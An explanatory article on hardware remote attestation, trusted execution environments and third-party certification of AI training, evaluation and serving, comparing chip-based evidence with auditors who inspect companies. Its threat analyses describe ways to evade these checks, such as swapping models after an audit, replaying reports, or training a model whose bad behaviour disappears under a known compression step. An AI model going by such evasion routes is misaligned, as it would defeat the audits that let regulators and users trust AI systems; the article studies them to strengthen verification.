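# Third-party attestation and certification of AI training and serving environments

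## How a computer proves what software it is running

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware sends someone elsewhere a signed report of what software the machine has loaded. Certification is a third party's statement that a system meets a specific requirement. Under several AI governance proposals, an outside body would certify how a company trains or serves an AI model, based at least partly on signed reports from the chips. People disagree about how far certifiers can rely on such reports, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens between a server powering on and an outsider accepting its report.

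Customers and regulators need proof of what software is running because they cannot see which weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) produced a particular answer from a hosted AI model, or whether the filters that ran during a safety evaluation are still running. A customer sends text over the internet and receives text back, while a regulator may have read a safety evaluation of a named model version. The company could replace the evaluated model with a cheaper one, and many customers might not notice.

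A company's own records do not prove what software it is running. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers an operator who tells a regulator that its service runs one particular audited model. Even complete, correctly signed logs can describe a model that never ran, because the signature shows only that the logging software had the signing key. Better evidence has to come from a layer beneath the software that the operator controls.

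### Three meanings of "attestation"

Bursell remarks in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that people in computing use the word "attestation" loosely. To a hardware engineer, an attestation is a report that a chip signs about the software loaded on it. To someone who secures software supply chains, it is a signed statement from a build service that a particular file came from particular source code by a particular process. To an auditor, it is a written opinion, signed by a person or a firm, on whether a claim about a company holds. People in AI governance use the word in something close to the auditor's sense. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide, describes shielded processors and then, directly below, describes attestations as documents that record a model's approved uses and support its annual review.

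Remote attestation is the hardware kind of attestation. The chip supplies only a hash of the software, so a certificate for an AI service might well need the other kinds too. A build statement can tie that hash to source code, but someone still has to judge whether the source code is any good.

### The shielded part of the processor

On an ordinary rented server, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. It manages each customer's memory, which it and anyone who controls it can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this access. It is a part of the processor whose memory and running code the hardware shields from the machine's operator. A TEE can also produce attestation reports.

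Most of the shielding is encryption. The processor encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, with keys that no software on the machine can read. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's version for virtual machines. Each protected virtual machine gets its own random key, which never leaves the encryption engine. A hypervisor that tries to read the protected memory gets only zeros. TDX cannot stop the hypervisor from overwriting that memory, but the processor marks the altered portion as poisoned, and the virtual machine halts when it next reads that portion.

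An earlier Intel design, SGX, protected single applications in a small area of memory, and developers had to write software specially for it. TDX and its AMD counterpart, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Ordinary server software can run in this "confidential virtual machine" with little change. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers this approach more promising for checking AI deployments than schemes that need entirely new chips.

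The user still has to trust the processor, its firmware and the software inside the virtual machine. Together these make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The operator can switch the machine off at any time, so *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) leaves availability out of the security objectives. A hostile operator can also learn something from the timing and pattern of memory accesses. Attacks on TEEs are a large part of the case against relying on them.

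### From power-on to a signed report

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one bit of the file changes the number, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same number. A measurement is a hash of a software component or configuration, which the hardware records as the component loads.

When a server powers on, code in the chip's read-only memory runs first. It loads the firmware, the firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts applications such as the program that serves a model. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next stage and records the hash before starting it. A tampered kernel could misreport the application it launches, but the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's own hash, so anyone who checks the record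 will see that the kernel is the wrong one. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call this layered attestation in *RFC 9334*. Nothing runs early enough to measure the code in read-only memory, so its manufacturer has to vouch for it. A component that must be trusted without being measured is called a root of trust.

The hashes go into a special register. Software cannot set this register to a value of its choice; it can only extend it, by the rule

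new value = H(old value || component hash)

where H is the hash function and || means writing one string of bytes after another. Intel TDX uses a hash function called SHA-384, which gives a 48-byte result, and its runtime registers start at zero. If F, K and S are the hashes of the firmware, the kernel and the model server, the register ends up holding H(H(H(0 || F) || K) || S).

Suppose the three components have the hashes 12, 45 and 80, and a toy rule replaces H. The rule multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the component's hash, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0 and becomes 12, then 129, then 983.

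| What the machine loads | After first component | After second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware (12), kernel (45), model server (80) | 12 | 129 | 983 |
| Altered firmware (13), the rest as approved | 13 | 136 | 032 |
| Altered kernel (46), the rest as approved | 12 | 130 | 990 |
| Altered model server (81), the rest as approved | 12 | 129 | 984 |
| Approved components, with the model server before the kernel | 12 | 164 | 193 |

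Changing any component, or the order of the components, changes the final value. But an altered kernel can defeat the toy rule. It leaves the register at 130, and if it then extends the register with 73 instead of the model server's 80, the result is 983, the approved value. To do the same with SHA-384, the kernel would need an input that hashes to one particular 384-bit number, and no one knows a practical way to find one. This is why Arthur and Challener write in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software cannot remove a measurement after the fact.

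TDX spreads its measurements over several registers. One covers the virtual machine's initial firmware and is fixed before the machine starts, and software can extend four others while the machine runs. AMD's SEV-SNP has a single launch measurement. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, that this measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, not the operating system. Developers have worked around this with "measured direct boot", in which the firmware file contains a table of hashes of the kernel, its start-up files and its settings, so that the launch measurement covers them as well.

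An outsider cannot rely on the register values until the hardware signs them. The outsider first sends a nonce, a random number never used before. On a TDX machine, a program inside the confidential virtual machine passes the nonce to Intel's security module, and the processor returns a report containing the nonce, the register values and the firmware version numbers. Only the same machine can check this report, so a separate shielded program, the quoting enclave, checks it and signs it with an attestation key. The signed result then goes to the outsider. Intel certifies a key belonging to that platform, and the platform key certifies the attestation key.

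The recipient of the report follows the signatures back to Intel and checks that Intel has revoked none of the keys. The recipient also checks that the nonce matches and that the firmware is recent enough to include known security fixes. Finally, the recipient compares the register values with reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. Intel's certificates only help establish whether the platform is genuine. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* makes clear that Intel expects customers to judge the contents of the report for themselves.

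The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the challenge went out, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. But the measurements in the report may date from a boot several weeks earlier, and the machine's state may change a second after the signing. Birkholz and colleagues say the aim is only to narrow the gap to something the recipient will accept.

A dishonest company could also forward the challenge to a machine running the expected software, return that machine's valid report, and serve the customer from a different one. Tying the report to the customer's connection prevents this. The server creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE and puts the hash of the public key into the report. A customer who sets up an encrypted connection using that key knows that the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine, provided the software there does not leak the private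 key.

Sokolov tried the sequence on a small scale, using a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip with the same kind of registers. One register held a stand-in for the model's measurement. A fresh report from the approved state passed. When Sokolov extended a different digest into the model's register, as would happen if the model were swapped, the signature was still valid but the values no longer matched the reference. The check also failed when Sokolov replayed the old report against a new nonce or attached a forged output to a valid report. This shows that the protocol can distinguish the approved state from these three kinds of tampering. Because the test used an emulated chip and a placeholder for the model, it doesn't show how well real hardware would hold up.

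### Who does what

*RFC 9334* comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It is an informational document, not a formal standard, but its vocabulary has become the usual one. It defines the roles in terms of what each produces and consumes and leaves open who fills them. For a hosted AI model, one plausible assignment would be this:

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | Who might fill it |
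|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | A server that belongs to a cloud operator and runs the AI developer's software |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The chip maker for firmware; the AI developer, or an auditor who has reviewed the code, for the serving software |
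| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | An auditor, the cloud operator or the chip maker |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A user, a business customer or a regulator |

The architecture lets one organisation hold several roles. If the AI developer supplies the reference values for its own software and the cloud operator does the verifying, the user still has to trust the companies involved. Eisoldt and colleagues found that every major cloud provider keeps control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervene in the attestation process itself, although the design assumes that nobody needs to trust the provider. Whichever organisations hold the other roles, the chip maker holds the keys at the top of the chain, which is relevant to who should issue certificates.

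Results can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the user receives the raw evidence from the server and forwards it to a verifier the user chooses. An auditor's certificate would be closer to the passport model. Thousands of users would not each have to contact the auditor, but they would rely on a result that may be hours or days old.

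### Adding the GPU

Large models do most of their computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own cores and memory outside the CPU's protection. Nvidia's recent GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends that protection to them. A GPU in this mode must work alongside a CPU that has a TEE. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads on clusters of servers, the CPU is the trust anchor of the pair.

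The GPU has its own chain of evidence, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, traces to an identity key fused into each chip. The GPU derives its attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates leading to Nvidia's root certificate, then requests the report, which the GPU signs together with a nonce. The report includes the GPU's driver and firmware versions. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the verifier uses these versions to fetch the matching reference values from a service that Nvidia runs, and compares them with the report one by one.

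*RFC 9334* calls machines of this sort composite devices, in which one lead attester gathers evidence from the other parts and sends it on. In C8s, the GPU's evidence goes into a combined report for the whole server, and a verification service checks it together with the CPU's measurements. The check on the GPU depends on the CPU's measurements because the program that collects the GPU's report runs inside the confidential virtual machine. The program's hash ought to be among those measurements, so if someone had altered the program to pass along a report from a different GPU, the measurements should fail to match.

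The protection also depends on the chip's generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but does not encrypt the GPU's own memory or protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. GPUs that work together therefore have to communicate securely through the host, which is slower. The newer Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) adds that the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence has passed verification. A frontier model generally needs several GPUs, so its certificate would have to account for the GPU generation named in the attestation reports.

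### Keys that depend on the report

Attestation improves security only if someone acts on the result, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The industry body advises that the verifier should hold some privilege and withhold it when a check fails. For AI models, the natural privilege is the key that decrypts the weights.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works. The weights arrive at the server encrypted. An agent inside the confidential virtual machine sends the CPU and GPU reports to a key broker outside the machine. The broker forwards them to an attestation service, which compares them with the reference values and leaves vendor-specific checks to NVIDIA's or Intel's verification service. The agent receives a token only if every check passes. It then exchanges the token for the key,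 and the software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

This design protects the owner of a model from whoever runs the servers. It does less for an outside customer. When one company owns the model, runs the servers and holds the keys, it is only checking itself. If an independent body held the keys, unapproved software could not open the encrypted weights, but the company trained the model and may well have kept another copy.

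### Linking a hash to code that someone has read

Suppose an AI company publishes a 48-byte measurement of its approved serving software. A user who finds the same number in a signed report learns that the company is running the software it said it was running, but not what that software does. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of a state that compels a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build. The hash of that build would still match its reference value. The group considers a hash meaningful only if it is tied to something like an audit or public code.

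Auditors read source code, but chips hash the binary files that compilers make from it. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different binaries, and therefore different hashes, because the compiler writes in the date or a folder name, or because one of them has a newer version of some tool. A reproducible build fixes the tools and inputs so that anyone can turn the same source code into an identical binary. An auditor can then read the code, build it, hash the result and publish the hash as a reference value, which anyone else with access to the code can check by repeating the build. Without a reproducible build, the user must rely on a signed statement from whoever compiled the software, and that party becomes part of the trusted computing base.

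Transparency logs help expose a company that shows the auditor one version of its software and quietly gives some users another. A transparency log is a public record to which its keeper can add entries, but nobody can delete or alter old entries without detection. Many such logs hash all their entries into a single value, much as the extended register does, and outsiders keep copies of that value. If the user's own program refuses to connect to a server whose measurement is missing from the log, the company cannot deploy a special version for one target without leaving a public trace. The log does not ensure that anyone has looked at the entries, but the risk of detection is some deterrent, and the entries provide evidence for later investigators.

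### What a valid report establishes

A valid report supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a genuine chip of a known type, with firmware of a known version, recorded the loading of software with the reported hashes and signed the record after the challenge was sent. If the chip and its keys are sound, this is much stronger evidence than a company's assurance. The report covers the model itself only if the machine also measured the weights, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this. It is harder to say whether any fixed hash can identify an AI system.

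The report identifies the software but does not show that it is secure. The chip measures a program the same way whether or not it has a security hole, and NVIDIA lists application flaws among the risks that its architecture does not cover. The shielding also does not protect data once the software sends it elsewhere. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant program in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms from the report that it is exactly the intended version. The program is written to send the user's prompts to Anthropic's Claude model over the internet, so Anthropic can read them even though every check passes.

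An attestation report covers only the machine that sent it. A company with ten thousand servers could submit flawless reports from a hundred of them and train an undeclared model on the rest. Completeness, the assurance that no relevant computing took place outside what the company declared and attested, requires other evidence, such as a count of the chips or monitoring of the data centre's power supply.

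## The case for certifying AI systems with hardware evidence

A program inside a TEE can hash data as well as software. It can read a training set, train a model or run a safety test, then hash the inputs and outputs and pass the hashes to the chip for signing. Supporters of hardware-based certification want to build certificates from these signed records. An outsider could then check which data a company trained on, how its model scored and which model answered a question, without taking the company's word for it.

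### Why an auditor might prefer a chip to a contract

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues observe in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that AI audits today rely on contracts or manual procedures, although developers and auditors often have good reason to distrust each other. A developer that hands over its weights risks a leak, and anyone with a copy can run the model. If an auditor hands over its test questions, the developer may train its next model on them. As a compromise, the auditor can send the questions to a model on the developer's servers, but it then has to trust the developer not to keep them and to give customers the same model later.

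A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets an evaluator test a model without the developer revealing its weights or the evaluator revealing its test data. Each side first uses remote attestation to check that the machine runs a program it accepts, then encrypts its material so that only that machine can decrypt it. The program runs the test and releases only the score. Supporters think this matters most for closed models, whose actual weights would often otherwise get no independent test.

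The resulting record is also easy to share. Anyone who has the chip maker's public key can check the signature, as often as they like, without the company's cooperation. Akkus and Rimac (2026), in *CACTEE*, designed their certificates so that they can still be checked after the machine that produced them is gone. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, points out that buyers may need to check a model before any official body has done so. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car after an accident, whose operator could prove in court that the model driving the car was the one that had passed the audit. They also expect the method to move the cost of testing from regulators, who are short of money, to developers. The method would also catch honest mistakes, such as a company deploying the wrong version of a model.

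### Following an answer back to the data

Bursell directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. He lists the places where someone could tamper with an AI system: the data sets, the training program, the model on its way to the servers, the model while it runs, the user's question and the answer. He proposes a chain of certificates as a remedy. The company puts its data sets and training program into a TEE, and the chip signs a hash of them to produce the first certificate, which the company embeds in the model it serves. That model also runs in a TEE, which produces a second certificate containing a key that the user's encrypted connection depends on. The second certificate includes the first, so a user who checks it can trace an answer back to the data.

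This chain has a gap if the first certificate covers only the data and the training program. A company could train one model honestly, collect the certificate and embed it in a different model. To prevent this, the training program must hash the finished weights before they leave the TEE, and the chip must sign that hash together with the others. The serving TEE then hashes the weights it loads, and the two hashes must match. More detailed designs for certifying training include the hash of the finished model.

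### An audit in which both sides keep their secrets

Schnabl and colleagues apply the idea to safety tests. Their protocol has three steps, each run in a newly started TEE. At the start of each step, the TEE puts a fresh public key into its attestation report. Anyone who wants to send it a secret checks the report, then uses that key to agree on a shared encryption key with the TEE.

The optional first step is to quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits at some loss of accuracy. The developer may need to do this because Nitro Enclaves, the Amazon TEE that Schnabl and colleagues used, has too little memory for large models. The developer sends the full model to the TEE, which quantizes it, hashes both versions and returns the quantized one encrypted. The chip's signature on the two hashes is evidence that the quantized model came from the full one.

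During the audit, the developer sends the compressed model to the TEE, and the auditor sends the test program and test data, which the auditor has agreed with a regulator beforehand. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code from either party cannot alter the hashes or the surrounding program. The TEE then outputs one aggregated score and shuts down.

In the third step, users query the model. The TEE fetches the earlier records from a transparency log and includes them in its opening report. It then loads the model from the developer, and shuts down if the model's hash does not match the records. A user who has checked the report sends an encrypted question and receives an encrypted answer with a signed record of the exchange. Every session starts in an empty TEE, so nothing from an earlier user remains. If the answer is harmful, the user can take the signed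 record to a regulator as proof that an audited model produced the answer.

| Step | Who shares an encryption key with the TEE | What the chip signs | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the model | The developer | Hashes of the full and the compressed model | Both hashes |
| Running the audit | The developer, for the model; the auditor, under a separate key, for the test program and data | Hashes of the model and of the audit, and the score | The hashes and the score |
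| Serving users | The developer, for the model; the user, for the conversation | The model's hash, the question, the answer and the score | Only the TEE's opening report; the record of the answer goes to the user |

One entry in this table needs a caveat. Schnabl and colleagues write that the signature in the audit step covers the score, but in their pseudocode the chip signs only the two hashes, and the TEE publishes the score alongside them. Anyone who builds the system should include the score in the signed data, because otherwise someone could attach a better score to a genuine record.

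Anyone can check from the hash of the audit that two models faced the same test, but not what the questions were or whether they were any good. For that, outsiders have to trust the auditor and the regulator who saw the test. They also have to trust the maker of the hardware, which for the prototype is Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that people can choose which signature to believe. But the secrecy of the developer's weights and the auditor's questions would then depend on the least secure chip.

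### What the prototype cost

For the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. XSum asks for short summaries, which a program scores by their similarity to a reference summary. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. ToxicChat contains messages to chatbots, some of them attempts to bypass the model's safety training, and a classifier counts the toxic replies.

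They ran the same tests on two ordinary processors, one with as many cores as the enclave and one with the same hourly price. A fourth run used a GPU, with the model at 16 bits per weight. Prices are per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
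| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Similarity of summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12). The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is lower because it compares the ordinary 4-core CPU with the GPU (2.61 / 0.12). Most of the enclave's extra cost comes from running without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves cannot use, rather than from attestation. The missing GPU accounts for a factor of about 22, and the enclave for a factor of 2.2. Most of that 2.2 arises because Amazon requires a machine with spare cores for the host system, so the user pays for a machine twice as large. The enclave runs only 10% slower than the 4-core CPU.

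Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a production version on GPUs that support attestation could have an overhead as small as 5 times. They did not build such a version or show how they arrived at the number.

The enclave's cost matters less for auditing than for serving. Auditing a million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU, but $58 is probably little next to the auditor's salary. The delay is more of a nuisance. A single enclave would take more than six days and the GPU less than an hour and a half, although the auditor could split the work among several enclaves. Companies are unlikely to serve millions of users at 48 times the usual cost and about two tokens a second, so the third step of the protocol depends on attested GPUs.

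### Can an audit of a compressed model stand for the full one?

Schnabl and colleagues say that the preparation step lets a developer serve the full model while convincing others that the audit of the compressed one is "a valid approximation". The signed hashes prove that the TEE made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. The paper's scores give some idea of when the approximation is safe.

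On MMLU, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and the full model 58.9%. With a gap like this, auditing the compressed model is a reasonable way to show that the full model meets a minimum standard, but a risky way to show that it stays below a limit. Suppose a regulator demands extra safeguards for any model that scores above 55% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the two models get the same scores on it as on MMLU. The compressed model would score below the threshold, and the company would then serve the full model without the safeguards it should have had. If the regulator instead required a medical assistant to score at least 50%, the compressed model's pass would be good evidence, because the full model would most likely do better.

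Not all of the gap comes from compression. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once, and the compressed model lost points by answering in the wrong format. Leaving out the answers that the scoring program could not read raises its score to 57.4%. Schnabl and colleagues also compared versions with 2, 4 and 8 bits per weight on ordinary machines. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions got 56.2% and 57.5% of readable MMLU answers right and had almost identical scores for summaries. This suggests that going from 8 bits to 4 does little harm to average performance, though the comparison did not include the full 16-bit model.

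The toxicity test used too few prompts to detect a small difference between the compressed and full models. They scored 2.4% and 2.6%, which is 12 and 13 toxic replies to 500 prompts. The same 4-bit model scored between 1.7% and 2.4% across three runs, a wider spread than the difference between the two models. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation to randomness in how the model picks its words. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the results are compatible with a true gap of about two percentage points in either direction, which is nearly as large as the toxicity rate itself. Narrowing this margin to half a point would take roughly 7,500 prompts for each model. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat, or about nine prompts in 500, consists of attempts to get round safety training, so the test provides very little evidence of how well either version would resist a determined attacker.

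A dishonest developer who knows in advance how the TEE will compress the model could also, in principle, train the full model so that some bad behaviour disappears under exactly that compression, and every hash would still match.

The simplest solution is to serve the model that was audited, which the protocol allows. Otherwise, the auditor should test the full model on an attested GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect one such GPU to hold the full Llama model, but they expect models that do not fit on a single GPU to still need a preparation step. These include the largest models, which regulators would most like to audit reliably.

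### Certifying how a model was made

A safety test covers a finished model, but a regulator may also want to know about what happened earlier, such as whether the training data represented women and men equally. Developers already publish short documents on such matters, called datasheets for data sets and model cards for models, but readers have to trust the developer to fill them in truthfully. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes having a trusted execution environment (TEE) fill them in and the chip sign them.

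Duddu and colleagues' system consists of four small programs, each in its own Intel SGX enclave. The first computes the make-up of a data set, such as the share of each sex. The second trains a model and signs a record containing hashes of the training data, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished weights. The third measures accuracy, fairness or robustness on a test set. The fourth answers queries and signs a record, called an "inference card", containing hashes of the model, the query and the answer.

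A developer could write an enclave program that reports "accuracy: 99%" without testing anything, and the chip would sign that output like any other. Laminator therefore needs someone to certify each program for the properties it may report. The verifier looks up the program's measurement and rejects any claim the program is not certified to make. Outside organisations also have to vouch for facts that no computation can establish, such as where a data set came from or whether a hash matches the genuine copy of a standard test set. Even this chip-centred design therefore leaves a good deal of work for human certifiers. The records also don't rule out bugs. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. A developer can prove that it used the technique, but not that the program applied it correctly.

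Laminator works only for small models. The largest one tested had about 15 million weights, and a text classifier with two million weights took 59 hours to train because the SGX enclave has no GPU. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, moved the approach to a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 and added the GPU's attestation to every record of work done there.

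The data was a harder problem, because a language model's training set may not fit into protected memory and so stays on a disk that the operator controls. If the TEE hashed the disk's contents at the start, the operator could replace some of the records afterwards. The TEE therefore has to hash each record as the training program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, and the result of an ordinary running hash, like the register in a measured boot, depends on that order.

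Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, whose result does not depend on the order. The TEE turns each record into a large number, multiplies all the numbers together and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime q:

multiset hash = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

Suppose three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and q is 11. Their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by q, whatever order the records arrive in. If the operator replaces the third record with one whose hash is 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. The real system uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes it impractical to find a substitute record that gives the same result. The TEE also attaches each record's position number before hashing. Without that number, an operator could supply record 9 when the program requested record 4, and bias the model by reordering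 its training data without changing the final hash.

Asokan, who worked on both systems, describes two places where the signed records might fail to connect. Developers usually clean their data before training, so the hash in the training record does not match the hash of the published data set. And whoever published the data set probably used an ordinary hash rather than a multiset hash. The newer system has an extra record for each of these cases. With capital letters standing for hashes, a complete chain might look like this:

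| Signed record | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Published data set (A) | Cleaned data set (B) |
| Binding | Cleaned data set | Its ordinary hash (B) and its multiset hash (C), signed as a pair |
| Training | Cleaned data set (C), architecture, settings | Model (D) |
| Fine-tuning | Model (D), further data, settings | Final model (E) |
| Evaluation | Final model (E), test set | Score |
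| Answering | Final model (E), question, earlier conversation | Answer |

With the missing links in Bursell's chain filled in, someone who receives an answer can follow the hashes from E back to A without seeing the weights or the cleaned data. If the company had swapped models after the evaluation, the E in the last row would differ from the E in the row above.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to confirm that an operator cannot forge or replay a record under the protocol. This result assumes that the hardware is sound and that the CPU and GPU form a single trusted unit.

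### What the signatures add to the bill

Both groups measured how much longer a job takes when the TEE also hashes and signs. The table gives the added time as a percentage of the time the same job takes without hashing and signing. For the newer system, the figures are for data that stays on disk, where applicable.

| Job | Duddu and colleagues (small models, CPU only) | Chantasantitam and colleagues (CPU and H100) |
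|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics of a data set | 0.4–2.1% | 74% |
| Training | 0.3% or less | 6% |
| Fine-tuning | not tested | 1–2% |
| Compressing a model | not tested | 5% |
| Evaluation | 0.35% or less | 8–13% (MMLU) |
| One answer | 40–3,955% | 84–198% |
| A session of 50 questions | not tested | 4–13% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report lower percentages because they divide the added time by the total time including hashing. Even so, two of their results slightly exceed the 11% ceiling given in their abstract.

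The chip's signature takes about a second at most in nearly all of these jobs, and hashing accounts for most of the remaining added time. Hashing takes about two and a half milliseconds per record whatever the job, which explains the pattern in the table. This adds little to fine-tuning, where the GPU spends hundreds of milliseconds on each record, but nearly doubles the time for simple statistics. When the data set fits into protected memory, the TEE can hash it once in the ordinary way, and the 74% overhead falls to 0.02%.

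A single answer is slow because the TEE has to hash the whole model first. For Llama-3.1-8B, hashing took 27 seconds and the answer took about 15. In a longer session the TEE hashes the model only once, so the added time per question becomes small. Duddu and colleagues had a similar problem with the chip's signature, which took about 29 milliseconds for a model that answered in less than one. They had the enclave create its own signing key at the start, had the chip attest to that key once, and signed the answers in software. By their timings, this reduced the added time to between 17% and 117%. (Their table lists 0.17 and 1.17 as percentages, but these are ratios.) Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, take about 13 minutes for one answer from a language model by Asokan's figures.

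These percentages exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, because both groups' baseline was the same job already running inside one. They can't be used to check the estimate of 5 times by Schnabl and colleagues. The training figure comes from GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on a single GPU, and shows that hashing the data need not slow training down much. Training on thousands of chips raises other difficulties, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave it for future work.

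### Location, energy use and secret source code

An auditor can measure a finished model's accuracy again, but cannot tell from the weights which country it was trained in or how much electricity the training used. The location can matter legally, because privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR restrict where companies may process personal data. Akkus and Rimac, of Nokia Bell Labs, designed their system to record such facts during the computation.

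In one design, a controller program in an SGX enclave sets up a confidential virtual machine and has sole administrator access to it. The owner of a data set, a model or a piece of software uploads it together with a public program that computes the property to be certified. The virtual machine runs this program without a network connection and hashes the inputs, the program and the outputs. The controller adds the location and energy use, then signs the certificate with a key that the hardware has attested.

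Akkus and Rimac tried this on twelve examples in Microsoft's cloud, using an H100 GPU. Testing a language model with 135 million weights on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult questions, took 65 minutes and used about 119 watt-hours. Counting the licences and comment languages in a collection of code took almost three hours. They did not run the same jobs without certification, so the overhead is unknown. None of the twelve examples involved training a model.

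Two of the examples were software builds, which may be the most useful for certifying a serving environment. A company that keeps its source code secret cannot offer the public a reproducible build. Akkus and Rimac suggest compiling the code inside the TEE instead. The certificate would then link the hash of the source code to the hash of the compiled program. An auditor could read the code under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash, and users could confirm that the program on the server came from the code the auditor read.

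The location and energy records are weaker evidence than the hashes. The controller estimates location from the region the cloud provider states, the provider's description of the machine, public databases of internet addresses, and the time signals take to reach computers in known places. The first two depend on the provider's word. A provider could also distort the signal times by routing traffic through other machines, and Akkus and Rimac have not yet added the reference measurements that might reveal this. The energy figure is an estimate from software tools and the chips' rated power, because a virtual machine in the cloud usually cannot read the power sensors. The signature shows that a known program produced these estimates, but it does not make them more accurate.

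All of these certificates depend on the chips keeping their keys secret and protecting their memory. Schnabl and colleagues expect memory encryption to defeat an attacker with physical access to the machine. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and so do Akkus and Rimac, who also assume that a model's owner does not collude with the server operator. A company that trains and serves its own models in its own data centres is both owner and operator, and its staff can physically access the servers at any time.

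## The case for certification by auditors with access to the company

People who want certification to rely on auditors argue that the claims that matter most to outsiders concern the company as a whole: which models its staff use internally, how well it guards the weights, and who decides that a model is safe enough to release. To check those claims, someone has to go inside the company, read its records and question its staff. If managers overrule their safety team and release a model that failed its tests, the servers will still produce valid attestation reports, because a chip records only which software it loaded.

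*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes this case at length. It proposes that outside auditors verify what developers of frontier AI say about safety and security, and judge the developers' practices against regulations, industry standards and the developers' own policies. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and his co-authors come from more than twenty other organisations. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models and would probably get more work if companies took the paper's advice.

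### What an audit of a single system misses

An auditor might test a company's public chatbot thoroughly and correctly find it safe, while the company runs a more capable model internally, with wider permissions and without the chatbot's filters. Anyone who reads the finding as applying to the whole company will be misled. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and think such errors are common.

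A change of settings can have the same effect. A company might connect its chatbot to a new tool or loosen a filter the week after the audit, without changing the weights. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that works through a long chain of smaller steps. A company may also guard its public service well but keep the weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

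Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Counting the chips and checking what they are running might reveal a training run that the company had not disclosed. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

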